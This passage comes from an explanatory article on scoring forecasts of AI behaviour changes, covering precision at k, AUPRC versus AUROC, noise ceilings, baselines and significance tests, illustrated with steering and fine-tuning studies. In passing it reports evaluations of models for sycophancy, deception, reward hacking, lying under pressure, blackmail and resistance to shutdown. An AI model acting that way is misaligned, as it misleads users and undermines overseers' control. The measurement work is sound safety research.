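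That reversal is probably noise, because a hit rate at a single threshold is much less certain than an AUROC. On the first dataset, the interval is 0.67 to 0.84 for AUROC and 0.33 to 0.77 for the hit rate. With only 50 compliant models, the threshold depends on the few with the highest scores. Stricter limits on false alarms need even more non-events. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports hit rates at 1% false alarms, and leaves the entry blank for any test set with fewer than 100 non-events, where a single false alarm would exceed the limit. AlignmentForecastBench's test set has 331 non-events, so a 1% limit would allow three false alarms and a 10% limit would allow 33. The 10% limit would give a much steadier estimate, but it would be useful only if a developer could investigate that many false alarms.

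## How good are the few behaviours the forecast puts at the top?

A limit on the false-alarm rate doesn't determine how many behaviours a team will have to test, and many teams can run only a fixed number of tests. A team that can run three careful tests after each fine-tuning run, for example, will test the three behaviours at the top of the forecast's list. If a team can run k tests, the obvious score is the share of those k tests that find something.

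### Precision, recall and lift

Suppose $m$ of $N$ behaviours have the event, and $h$ of the $k$ behaviours at the top of the list are among them. Then

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{h}{k}, \qquad \text{recall at } k = \frac{h}{m}, \qquad \text{lift at } k = \frac{h/k}{m/N}.$$

Precision is the share of tests that find an event, and recall is the share of all events that the tests find. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, so random picks have an average lift of 1, and a lift of 2 means the tests find twice as many events as the same number of random picks would on average.

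In the invented example, let the event again be a change of at least 10 points in either direction. Four behaviours changed that much (verbosity, sycophancy, refusal and admitting error), so the base rate is 0.40. Each list ranks behaviours by the absolute size of the forecast change. Forecaster 1's list starts with giving examples, clarifying questions, admitting error and verbosity. Forecaster 2's starts with verbosity, admitting error, refusal and hedging.

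| k | Forecaster 1: precision | Recall | Lift | Forecaster 2: precision | Recall | Lift |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0/1 | 0/4 | 0.0 | 1/1 | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 3/3 | 3/4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 1.3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 2/4 | 1.0 | 4/5 | 4/4 | 2.0 |

Forecaster 2 is the better choice for a team with three tests. If only rises of at least 10 points count, the list ranks forecasts by their signed values. Forecaster 1 is then better at k = 4, because its list includes both rises, while Forecaster 2's includes only one.

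*Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) justifies precision at k by imagining a user who looks at exactly the first k search results. An auditor who runs all k tests is in the same position, so neither the order within the top k nor the order below it matters. Forecaster 2 would still score 3/3 if it had put sycophancy last. The metric suits an auditor who stops at the first serious problem less well, because that auditor benefits from having the problem ranked first.

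Precision at k also has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of how many relevant items exist, according to an online textbook on search engines from the Stanford NLP Group. A team can calculate it from the k tests it ran, while recall and lift also depend on the behaviours it left untested. However, the textbook describes precision at k as the least stable of the common measures, and one that averages badly over searches because the number of relevant items affects it so strongly.

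### Coarse steps and lucky picks

Precision at 3 has only four possible values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so a single borderline case can change it a lot. If the threshold is raised from 10 points to 15, refusal, which fell by 12, no longer meets it, and Forecaster 2's precision at 3 drops from 100% to 67%.

The highest possible score isn't always 1 either. If $k$ is larger than the number of events, $m$, some of the $k$ tests can't find an event. The possible scores run from 0 to $\min(k, m)/k$ in steps of $1/k$ (*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales*, 2021). With four events, Forecaster 2's 4/5 at $k = 5$ is the highest possible score.

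Precision at k is hard to average meaningfully across interventions, partly because the highest possible score depends on how many large side effects each intervention has. A perfect list of five scores 1.0 for an intervention with eight large side effects but only 0.4 for one with two. One remedy is to divide the hits by $\min(k, m)$ instead of $k$, where $m$ is the number of large side effects, so that a perfect list always scores 1. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk, 2025) uses this correction for a related metric.

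Short lists also leave a lot of room for luck. If someone picks $k$ behaviours at random, the number of hits $X$ follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

$$P(X = h) = \frac{\binom{m}{h}\binom{N-m}{k-h}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

Random picks have an expected precision of $m/N$, the base rate, whatever the value of $k$, but their precision varies widely when $k$ is small. Three random picks from the ten behaviours contain no event 17% of the time, one event 50%, two events 30% and three events 3%. So random picks do at least as well as Forecaster 1's 1/3 in 83% of attempts, and match Forecaster 2's 3/3 in 3%. With four picks, the chance of at least three hits is 12%, so Forecaster 2's 3/4 is rather weak evidence of skill. An evaluator needs many interventions to learn much about the quality of a forecaster's shortlists.

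A looser criterion is that the shortlist contains at least one event. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows that random picks can meet this criterion almost as often as a search system does. In one of its tests, about 5% of a collection of newsgroup posts counted as relevant to each query. Two search systems put at least one relevant post in their first 100 results for more than 99% of queries, but 100 random posts would have included one about 99% of the time. The paper's rule of thumb is that the criterion stops being informative once a random shortlist would contain three to five events on average, because random picks then succeed 95 to 99% of the time.

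### Why a good AUROC can come with a poor shortlist

Precision follows from the hit rate $H$, the false-alarm rate $F$ and the base rate $\pi$. Out of $N$ cases, $\pi N$ have the event, and the user flags $H \pi N$ of those. The other $(1-\pi)N$ cases produce $F(1-\pi)N$ false alarms. Dividing the flagged events by everything flagged gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi) F}.$$

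Suppose a forecaster finds 80% of events and raises a false alarm for 10% of non-events. For 1,000 cases:

| | Base rate 40% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Events | 400 | 10 |
| Events flagged | 320 | 8 |
| Non-events flagged | 60 | 99 |
| Precision | 84% | 7% |
| Lift | 2.1 | 7.5 |

If the forecaster only answers yes or no, its AUROC is 0.85 in both columns. But a team that tested every behaviour the forecaster flagged would find something in five out of six tests at the higher base rate, and in one out of thirteen at the lower one.

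Lift is higher for the rare event, even though 99 of the 107 tests there find nothing. This is because lift measures how much better the list is than random picks, while precision measures how many tests each find takes. Reporting only lift can make a nearly useless shortlist look impressive, and reporting only precision can do the same for a list that is no better than chance. Repantis and colleagues give the example of a list with 10% precision, which is no better than random picks if 10 of 100 items are relevant, but a hundred times better if 10 of 10,000 are.

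The same formula is simpler in odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{H}{F}.$$

At a base rate of 1%, half of the flagged cases will be real only if the hit rate is 99 times the false-alarm rate. A forecaster that finds 80% of events would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%. False-alarm rates that low occupy only the leftmost 0.8% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis.

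*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, simulates a rare event for which AUROC is 0.95 but average precision is only 0.32. Average precision summarises precision over lists of different lengths. The guide treats this result as a reason to distrust AUROC when events are rare. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* disagrees. In its simulation, the same point on the curve corresponds to a precision of 0.87 or 0.39, depending on the base rate. It argues that the curve describes the forecaster separately from the base rate, and that anyone who knows the base rate can work out the precision.

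AUROC describes the forecaster accurately, but someone who reads an AUROC of 0.95 as "the warnings are nearly always right" will be badly wrong. Keeping AUROC and precision separate also helps when moving from a benchmark to real use, because precision depends on the base rate. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, precision would be 69% at the 22% base rate of Chen and colleagues' test set, but 14% for a developer whose datasets are mostly harmless, with a base rate of 2%. This assumes that events and non-events are as easy to tell apart in real use as in the benchmark.

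### The area under the precision-recall curve

An evaluator who doesn't know the budget can look at every k. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the list grows from one behaviour to all of them. Researchers usually calculate the area under it (AUPRC) as average precision: take the precision at the rank of each event, then average over the events. Forecaster 1 has its four events in places 3, 4, 7 and 8, so its average precision is

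$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{4} + \tfrac{3}{7} + \tfrac{4}{8}\right) = 0.44.$$

Forecaster 2 has them in places 1, 2, 3 and 5, which gives 0.95.

Chance level for AUPRC is roughly the base rate, but only in long lists. For a complete random ranking, a formula from Manzhos and colleagues gives an expected average precision of

$$\frac{m-1}{N-1} + \frac{N-m}{N(N-1)}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N}\right).$$

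With ten behaviours and four events, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.53. Forecaster 1's 0.44 is therefore worse than chance, although it is above the base rate of 0.40. With 426 cases and 95 events, as in Chen and colleagues' test set, the expected value is 0.233 and the base rate is 0.223, so the difference hardly matters.

*Context–Answer Metamodels* uses AUPRC to check whether its forecasts of activations are good enough to predict behaviour. It trains probes on the activations of real answers, then applies them to the forecast activations. The test set has four answers to each of 532 held-out prompts from WeirdChat, a collection of unexpected AI behaviours. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, labels which answers show a behaviour.

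The behaviours fall into four groups, such as deception and self-harm, with different base rates, so AUPRCs aren't comparable across groups. The study therefore marks each group's base rate on its chart. In all four groups, one of its forecasting methods, a small neural network that predicts the average activation, has a higher AUPRC than a baseline that doesn't forecast the answer, though some of the gains are small. By AUROC, a different method comes first in each group.

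A forecast made before the model answers gives all four answers to a prompt the same score, so if only one of them is deceptive, the forecast can't rank it above the other three. This caps the forecast's precision, and the cap is lower for behaviours that appear in only some of a prompt's answers.

Many researchers choose AUPRC over AUROC when events are rare. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential argument for precision-recall plots, which was that people misread the false-alarm axis of a ROC plot when non-events are common. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) accept that the plots are useful but object to preferring AUPRC as a general rule. They found 424 papers that claim AUPRC is better for rare events, 167 of them without a citation, and they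 prove that the difference between the two metrics is how they weight mistakes.

When a forecast ranks a non-event directly above an event, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. Forecaster 1 has two such pairs. Moving admitting error above clarifying questions, into second place, would raise average precision from 0.44 to 0.48. Moving sycophancy above humour, into sixth place, would raise it only to 0.46. Either swap would raise AUROC from 0.50 to 0.54.

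McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUPRC when false alarms matter more, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests, and AUROC when misses matter more, as in cancer screening. Both concerns apply to an audit of behaviours, since tests take time and an unnoticed drop in refusals could be serious. A team that knows how many behaviours it can test doesn't need to choose between AUPRC and AUROC. Precision at k gives the share of its tests that find real changes, and recall at k gives the share of real changes that it finds.

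### Two shortlists in the steering study

Ong and colleagues scored shortlists of steering side effects in two ways, with very different results.

One analysis counts every effect that passes a loose significance test, with no correction for the number of tests. By this standard, steering one behaviour typically affects 28 of 66 others on Gemma-3-4B and 35 on Qwen2.5-7B, so random picks have a precision of 0.42 to 0.53. At k = 2, methods that look up how other steering directions affected the same model scored 0.82 to 0.92 by naming the behaviours that change no matter which one is steered. In a related check with a stricter significance test, no method's list was far above the base rate of 0.38 to 0.53. The difference in tests does not seem enough to explain the gap between this result and the scores of 0.82 to 0.92.

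The other analysis counts a pick as right only if its effect is among the largest tenth, regardless of direction. The auditor gets five tests for each steered behaviour. Random picks would be right about 10% of the time.

| Precision at 5 | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Per-target average | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Propagation (the forecaster) | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

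The per-target average is the earlier baseline that predicts each behaviour's usual shift. The nearest-neighbour method copies the side effects of the most similar direction already measured. Both need a large set of measured side effects. Even without such a set, propagation is two and a half to three and a half times as good as chance.

Each steered behaviour has only about four large effects on average, among 37 to 46 behaviours to choose from. Even perfect lists of five would therefore have an average precision below a limit that ranges from 0.74 to 0.92, depending on the model. The per-target average is closer to the best possible score than it looks from the raw scores.

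The results differ mainly because the two analyses define the event differently. When about half of all behaviours count as hits, precision can be at most about twice the chance level, but when only a tenth count, it can be several times chance. On Gemma-3-4B, five random picks would include at least one statistically real effect 94% of the time, but at least one large effect only about 41% of the time, if 4 of 42 behaviours have one. Counting every statistically real effect also gives full credit for effects that hardly matter, since the study can detect shifts of roughly a tenth of a point on the judge's four-point scale. A developer would learn more from the analysis that counts only the largest tenth of effects.

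Propagation does better with five tests for each steered behaviour than it did when the researchers flagged the top tenth of all cases at once, where it scored 19, 23 and 18%. A likely reason is that the forecasts are more comparable within one steering direction than between directions.

### Does precision at k only measure the base rate?

Ong and colleagues use the analysis of all real effects as a negative control, to show what a misleading metric looks like. They argue that precision at k reflects how often the measured behaviours change in general, while rank correlation over the whole signed profile isolates what a forecast adds beyond that general rate.

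Lift corrects for the overall base rate, but not for each behaviour's own base rate, which is high for a behaviour that changes under almost any steering. A method could list the same behaviours for every steering direction and still have a lift of about 2. So the objection is right that a high precision at k doesn't show that a method captures anything specific to the intervention.

Knowing which way behaviours usually move also earns some credit under rank correlation. For a new steered behaviour, the per-target average has a rho of 0.26, 0.19 and 0.15 on the three models, compared with 0.35, 0.39 and 0.35 for propagation. With all 67 behaviours included, the average even beats propagation on Gemma-3-4B, by 0.26 to 0.22. Rank correlation favours propagation mostly because the metric scores direction. Subtracting each behaviour's average shift before scoring would isolate the forecast's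 contribution much better than changing the metric would.

An auditor wants to find large effects, whatever makes them predictable. With five tests, an auditor using the per-target average would find 2.7, 2.2 and 2.1 large effects on the three models, compared with 1.3, 1.7 and 1.3 using propagation. It would be odd to prefer propagation here because it is more specific to the intervention. Chen and colleagues deliberately give their forecaster similar background information, in the form of each failure mode's past rate of emergence. Precision at k is therefore the right metric for choosing tests, and it is useful to know that a simple average does well on it. However, someone steering a model for the first time can't use the average, because they have no measured side effects to calculate it from.

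The auditor's case is weaker if the team runs more than one audit. The per-target average puts nearly the same behaviours at the top every time, and a sensible team would soon test those after every intervention anyway. The team would then need a forecast to find large effects among the other behaviours.

Suppose that verbosity and admitting error change after almost any fine-tuning, so the team in the invented example always tests them. Those two behaviours were Forecaster 1's only hits at k = 4. Leaving them out of the score avoids giving credit for what the team already knew. Of the eight remaining behaviours, sycophancy and refusal have large changes. Forecaster 1's top three among these eight are giving examples, clarifying questions and hedging, which include neither. Forecaster 2's are refusal, hedging and sycophancy, which include both. Precision at 3 on the remaining behaviours is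 therefore 0/3 for Forecaster 1 and 2/3 for Forecaster 2.

Leaving out the standing set also protects forecasts of behaviours that rarely change. McDermott and colleagues prove that when one group of cases has a much lower base rate than another, the correction that raises AUPRC most tends to lie entirely within the group with the higher rate. They simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made the small change to the ranking that raised AUPRC most. The 5% group benefited, and in the more realistic version of the simulation the ranking of the 1% group got worse. A developer who tunes a forecaster on AUPRC pooled across all behaviours could therefore improve its forecasts of verbosity but worsen its forecasts of something rare, such as resistance to shutdown.

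## How much of a score comes from noise or from a simple baseline?

Judging a score requires comparing it with a noise ceiling and a simple baseline. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect forecaster would get, given the error in the measured outcomes. A rank correlation of 0.35 is good if the ceiling is 0.5, but poor if a baseline such as a table of past averages gets 0.5.

### Calculating a noise ceiling

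Even a forecaster who knew every true shift would score below 1, because the evaluator can only compare the forecasts with measured shifts, which contain error. To estimate the shortfall, the evaluator splits the test prompts into two halves, measures every shift on each half, and correlates the two sets of results. This correlation, $r$, is the split-half reliability.

Let $T$ be the variance of the true shifts across behaviours and $E$ the variance of the measurement error when all the prompts are used. Each half has only half the prompts, so its error variance is $2E$, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) explains for recordings of brain activity. If the errors in the two halves are independent, the halves have only the true shifts in common, which gives

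$$r = \frac{T}{T + 2E}.$$

The reliability of the full measurement, $R$, has $E$ in place of $2E$. Solving the first equation for $E$ and substituting gives the Spearman–Brown correction:

$$R = \frac{T}{T + E} = \frac{2r}{1 + r}.$$

A perfect forecast has variance $T$, the measured shifts have variance $T + E$, and their covariance is $T$. Their correlation is therefore

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{T\,(T+E)}} = \sqrt{R} = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}.$$

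Some papers use "noise ceiling" for $R$ itself. *VIPBench* (2026), which compares AI models with human listeners at telling voices apart, reports a noise ceiling of 0.705. This is the limit on $R^2$, the share of variance a model explains, so the limit on the correlation is its square root, 0.84.

An evaluator who knows the measurement error can calculate the ceiling without the split. In the invented example, the ten measured shifts have a variance of 141. With 200 conversations before fine-tuning and 200 after, each shift has a standard error of about 4 points, so the error variance is about 16 and the true variance about 125. The ceiling for Pearson's r is then √(125/141) = 0.94, and Forecaster 1's r of 0.80 is 85% of it. With 50 conversations before and 50 after, the standard error would double and the ceiling would fall to 0.81.

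### The ceiling in the steering study

For a new steered behaviour on Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found a split-half reliability of 0.52, calculated within each profile and then averaged. This puts the ceiling on a forecaster's correlation at √(1.04/1.52) = 0.83, so their forecaster's rho of 0.35 is about 43% of the ceiling. On Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the ceilings are 0.89 and 0.91, the forecaster reaches 44% and 39% of them. The formula for the ceiling is exact for Pearson's r but only approximate for rho.

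The ratio also estimates how well the forecast would correlate with error-free shifts. This makes it better than the raw score for comparing studies, because the raw score depends on how much testing the researchers did. If Ong and colleagues had used twice as many prompts, the ceiling on Gemma-3-4B would have risen to about 0.90 and the same forecasts would have scored about 0.39.

A ceiling only accounts for errors that differ between the two halves. The same judge model scored both halves here, so if it consistently scores long answers as empathetic when they aren't, that error counts as part of the true shift. The ceiling then describes how well anyone could predict this judge's scores, including its consistent errors.

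The ceiling also depends on how much detail the forecast is supposed to predict. On Gemma-3-4B, side effects measured separately for each of six sets of prompts had a split-half agreement of 0.66, which gives a ceiling of 0.89. The differences between each set's side effects and the average over all six sets had a split-half agreement of only 0.28, which gives a ceiling of about 0.66.

The reference method that steers the model and reads the probes from its real activations helps show why a forecaster falls short of the ceiling, because it makes no error in predicting how the steering carries forward. On Gemma-3-4B it scored 0.33, compared with 0.27 for an untuned version of the forecast. So only about a tenth of the gap to the ceiling comes from errors in predicting the activations, and the rest comes from the probes. With probes refitted on the measured side effects of other steering directions,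 the readings reached 0.65. The activations evidently contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract.

Forecasts can be noisy too. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares neural networks with people who rated how authentic images looked. Its ceiling is the square root of the reliability of the people's ratings times the reliability of the networks' predictions, which vary between training runs. This ceiling is sensible for testing whether networks and people respond to the same features, but a ceiling for scoring a forecaster should include only the error in the outcomes, because the user has to rely on the noisy forecast.

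### Models' predictions about themselves

Blandfort and Pawar needed both a ceiling and a baseline to test whether a model's description of its own behaviour is really about that model. Their nine evaluations cover demographic bias, factual knowledge, sycophancy, reward hacking (picking a wrong answer because it earns more points), misuse of tools under pressure, lying under pressure, two behaviours of an airline's customer service agent, and harmful acts such as blackmail. They tested six small and mid-sized models once each, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

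The score was Pearson's r between the predicted and measured rates across conditions, calculated for each combination of model and evaluation and then averaged. A prediction that is the same for every condition has no defined correlation, and was scored as zero. This rule matters because some models predict that they will never show the behaviour being tested. For example, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer under pressure 0% of the time in every subject. Leaving out such cases would have raised a method's average by removing its failures.

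Blandfort and Pawar set the ceilings by simulating repeated measurements from each measured rate and its sample size. They dropped six of the 108 combinations because the estimated reliability was below 0.5, and nine more because the model never showed the behaviour. This filter depends only on measured behaviour, so it can't favour any method. But the results provide little evidence about the best-behaved models, since seven of the nine combinations with no instances of the behaviour came from Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

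They compared fifteen prediction methods, chose the settings on development data, and scored the test set once. Eight of the methods show the pattern:

| Basis of the forecast | Average r | Median share of ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model asked about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, shown its own past rates | 0.19 | 0.23 |
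| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same past rates | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the exact test items | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, same items | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Models shown the exact items score 0.24, but they seem to be describing AI assistants in general rather than drawing on knowledge of themselves. The same question about "capable AI agents in general" does just as well (the difference is −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.03), and other models' answers about themselves do better. When Blandfort and Pawar also scored each model's answers against every other model's behaviour, the answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of others.

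Noise in the answers doesn't explain the low scores. When the researchers repeated the questions, the predictions had a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95, which would lower a correlation by about a tenth at most. Model size doesn't explain them either, since the frontier models described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones did, though the margin of error is wide. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some self-predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly learning to describe how it behaved before the fine-tuning.

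Replacing Pearson's r with Spearman's rho changed no conclusion. The largest change in any method's average was for other models' measured behaviour, which fell from 0.53 to 0.48. Results on single evaluations moved by up to 0.22, so the choice of coefficient would have mattered more in a study with only one evaluation.

### What a strong baseline means

Since an average over other models can only predict what models have in common, Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation is specific to one model. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and $c$ is the noise ceiling, the specific share is

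$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

The share of variation specific to a model, rather than common to other models, is about 0.04 for factual knowledge, where models largely find the same subjects hard, and 0.10 for reward hacking. A model could hardly show self-knowledge on these tests, because so little of its behaviour is specific to it. The share is about 0.97 for policy violations by the airline agent, so failure there is more informative. That estimate rests on only seven conditions per model, and the other models' average scored −0.09 on the test set but 0.32 on the development data. Even a score of 0.32 would leave a large specific share, because its square is only about 0.1.

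For this reason, Blandfort and Pawar treat the other models' average as a measure of shared structure and don't require self-predictions to beat it. They measure what self-predictions add when that average is held fixed. Self-predictions made from descriptions alone add no detectable information (partial correlation 0.04, interval −0.06 to 0.14), and those made from the exact items add a little (0.12, interval 0.05 to 0.20).

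Other behaviour has no pattern shared between models. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures how much irrelevant text in the prompt changes a model's answers to each question, using 20 trials with the text and 20 without. The correlations between different models' changes are close to zero. Noise can't be the reason, because on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, it would only reduce a true correlation of 0.30 to about 0.22. The average change in other models would therefore be useless for predicting how a given model's answers change.

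In the steering study, the behaviour the researchers measured explains 34 to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, depending on the model, while the behaviour they steered explains only 5 to 15%. This is why past averages did so well at choosing five behaviours to test.

Fine-tuning seems to work differently. In Chen and colleagues' training cases, the dataset accounts for 33% of the variance in whether a failure mode emerged, the model for 19% and the failure mode itself for 8%. The remaining 40% is due to particular combinations of these factors and noise. The most useful average would therefore be over past runs on the same dataset, but a developer has no past runs for a new dataset.

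### Subtracting the average

Suppose Forecaster 1 gives the same ten numbers whatever dataset the developer uses. Its rho in the invented example would still be 0.85, because its list happens to resemble how these behaviours moved, but the list would contain no information about this dataset. The evaluator can't detect this from one profile. With several interventions, the evaluator can centre the data by subtracting each behaviour's average over all interventions from its measured shifts, doing the same with the forecasts, and scoring what is left. Forecaster 1's centred forecasts would all be zero, because its numbers never differ from their averages.

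When Ong and colleagues centred their results for all 67 behaviours, their forecaster's rho for a new steered behaviour fell only from 0.22 to 0.19 on Gemma-3-4B, and from 0.27 to 0.26 on Qwen2.5-7B. Most of its skill is therefore specific to the steering direction. The ceilings for centred profiles are 0.78 and 0.90, so the forecaster's rho is about a quarter of the highest possible.

The averages baseline, which had beaten the forecaster on Gemma-3-4B with 0.26, collapses to −1. This follows from the arithmetic. Let $M_{ij}$ be the shift in behaviour $j$ under intervention $i$, and $\bar M_j$ the average over all $n$ interventions. The baseline forecasts intervention $i$ from the average of the others, so after centring its forecast is

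$$\frac{n \bar M_j - M_{ij}}{n-1} - \bar M_j = -\,\frac{M_{ij} - \bar M_j}{n-1}.$$

This is the centred outcome with its sign reversed and its size reduced. Leaving a high value out of an average lowers the average, so the correlation is exactly −1. Past averages have no specific information, so it would be fairer to describe their centred score as "none" than to conclude that they mislead.

A simple property of the intervention, such as its strength, can also account for part of a score. Ong and colleagues predicted how steering directions would rank by total side effects, using only the predicted size of the change in activations, and got rhos of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 on the three models. But they had steered disruptive directions more gently to keep the text coherent, and the maximum strength was correlated with both the forecast and the outcome. With strength held fixed, the correlations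 were 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56. These may be too low, since a direction's maximum strength partly reflects how disruptive it is.

### Why pooling misleads

Pooling cases from different behaviours or interventions into one score can reverse a relationship. In AlignmentForecastBench, failure modes that emerge easily also tend to have a higher rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning, so a higher starting rate goes with more emergence across failure modes. Within a single failure mode, though, the cases that emerged had usually started with a slightly lower rate.

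Some invented numbers show how both can be true:

| | Starting rates of three models | Later rises (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 20%, 22%, 24% | 12, 11, 10 |
| Deception | 2%, 4%, 6% | 3, 2, 1 |

Using the starting rate as the forecast gives a rho of 0.54 over all six cases but −1 within each behaviour. The pooled score is positive only because sycophancy starts higher and rises more than deception.

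Chen and colleagues consider the negative link between starting rate and shift within failure modes largely mechanical. The shift is the final rate minus the starting rate, so overestimating the starting rate by 2 points means underestimating the shift by 2 points. Any forecast that uses the measured starting rate shares this error with the outcome. Measuring the starting rate twice, once for the forecast and once for the shift, would remove the shared error. On the benchmark's test cases, the starting rate alone had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing, so the pooled link did not help predict shifts for new models and datasets either.

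Instead of pooling, one can score each intervention separately and average the scores. Predictions then get no credit for identifying which interventions have large effects overall, and no penalty for using a different scale for each one. In the steering study, agreement between the two halves of the prompts on Gemma-3-4B was 0.73 when all the side effects were ranked together, but averaged only 0.52 within a profile. This is probably because some steering directions have much larger effects than others, and both halves reproduce those differences easily.

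A developer who wants to know what one planned change will do needs the average of scores computed separately for each group, while a pooled score suits someone who has to pick out the worst cases from many interventions. Averaging gives every group the same weight regardless of size, so in Blandfort and Pawar's results a group of seven conditions counts as much as a group of 33. Some groups have no defined score, and the evaluator needs a rule for handling them. When Chen and colleagues averaged AUROC within failure modes, they used only groups that contained both events and non-events.

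### How many independent cases are there?

A rank correlation over a few items is very unstable. If the forecast is unrelated to the outcome, rho has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ over $n$ items. Moving the top item of a perfect forecast to the bottom lowers rho from 1 to $1 - 6/(n+1)$.

| Items ranked | Standard deviation of rho by chance | Rho after one item moves from top to bottom |
|---:|---:|---:|
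| 4 | 0.58 | −0.20 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 23 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 42 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

A random ordering of four items has a one in 24 chance of being perfect. With eight items, about a third of random orderings have a rho above 0.38 or below −0.38. Averaging rho over many profiles reduces this noise. Ong and colleagues ranked four core safety behaviours for each steering direction, and on Gemma-3-4B the average rho was 0.18 for their forecaster and 0.04 for a baseline of past averages. For random orderings, the average rho over 52 independent profiles would have a standard error of 0.08, so the forecaster's result is encouraging but uncertain. On a broader set of ten safety behaviours, past averages did slightly better than the forecaster.

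Neither the profiles nor the behaviours within them are fully independent. By one measure, the side effects in the steering study vary in only about five independent ways, compared with 23 to 26 in shuffled data. A profile of 42 behaviours therefore provides much less evidence than 42 unrelated behaviours would.

Evaluators usually estimate a score's uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw cases at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original data, recalculate the score, repeat this thousands of times, and measure how much the score varies. When cases come in groups, evaluators should draw whole groups, as Ong and colleagues do with each steered behaviour and its side effects.

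Resampling whole failure modes instead of single conversations can make uncertainty intervals much wider. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a training dataset, then had an AI auditor, GPT-5.5, hold long conversations with the resulting model and rate its behaviour from 1 to 10. There were 1,500 conversations, 100 for each of 15 failure modes. Resampling by failure mode made the intervals 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide. The filtered model was rated 0.09 points worse than the model before fine-tuning, with an interval from 0.20 better to 0.40 worse, so the audit doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the model worse.

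Cases in a group don't have to be very similar for this to happen. If there are $m$ cases in each group and any two of them have a correlation of $c$, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,c.$$

With $m = 100$, a correlation of only 0.08 multiplies the variance by nine and the width of the interval by three, so the 1,500 conversations contain about as much information as 170 independent ones.

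Comparing two methods on the same cases removes some of this uncertainty, because a difficult group lowers both scores. In the same audit, the filtered model was rated 0.12 better than one trained on a random half of the data. The interval for the difference, −0.25 to −0.01, just excludes zero, even though Chen and colleagues sampled whole failure modes.

### What a permutation test rules out

A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a score as extreme as the real one. Ong and colleagues shuffled the measured shifts within each held-out profile, recalculated the average rho, and repeated this 200 times. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is

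$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

With 200 shuffles, p can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005, however good the forecast is.

Such a test measures different things depending on what the evaluator shuffles. Shuffling behaviours within a profile tests whether the forecast orders them better than chance, and a table of each behaviour's average past shift could pass. Shuffling which profile belongs to which intervention is a harder test, because knowing the usual shifts no longer helps. Ong and colleagues used this version for their centred results and got p < 0.001. They also refitted the probes with the steered behaviours' labels shuffled. On Gemma-3-4B this lowered rho from 0.65 to 0.23, and the remaining 0.23 is roughly what knowing the usual shifts contributes.

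Small studies may be unable to reach statistical significance. To compare two methods, Blandfort and Pawar randomly reversed the sign of the difference between them for each model and evaluation pair. An evaluation with only five usable models has 32 sign patterns, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or about 0.06.

### Choosing a setting by the score it is meant to improve

Most forecasting methods have settings, such as which layer of the model to read. If researchers try many settings and report the best score, part of that score is luck. For a method with no predictive power and 28 independent settings, tested on 18 items, the best rho would be about 0.5 on average.

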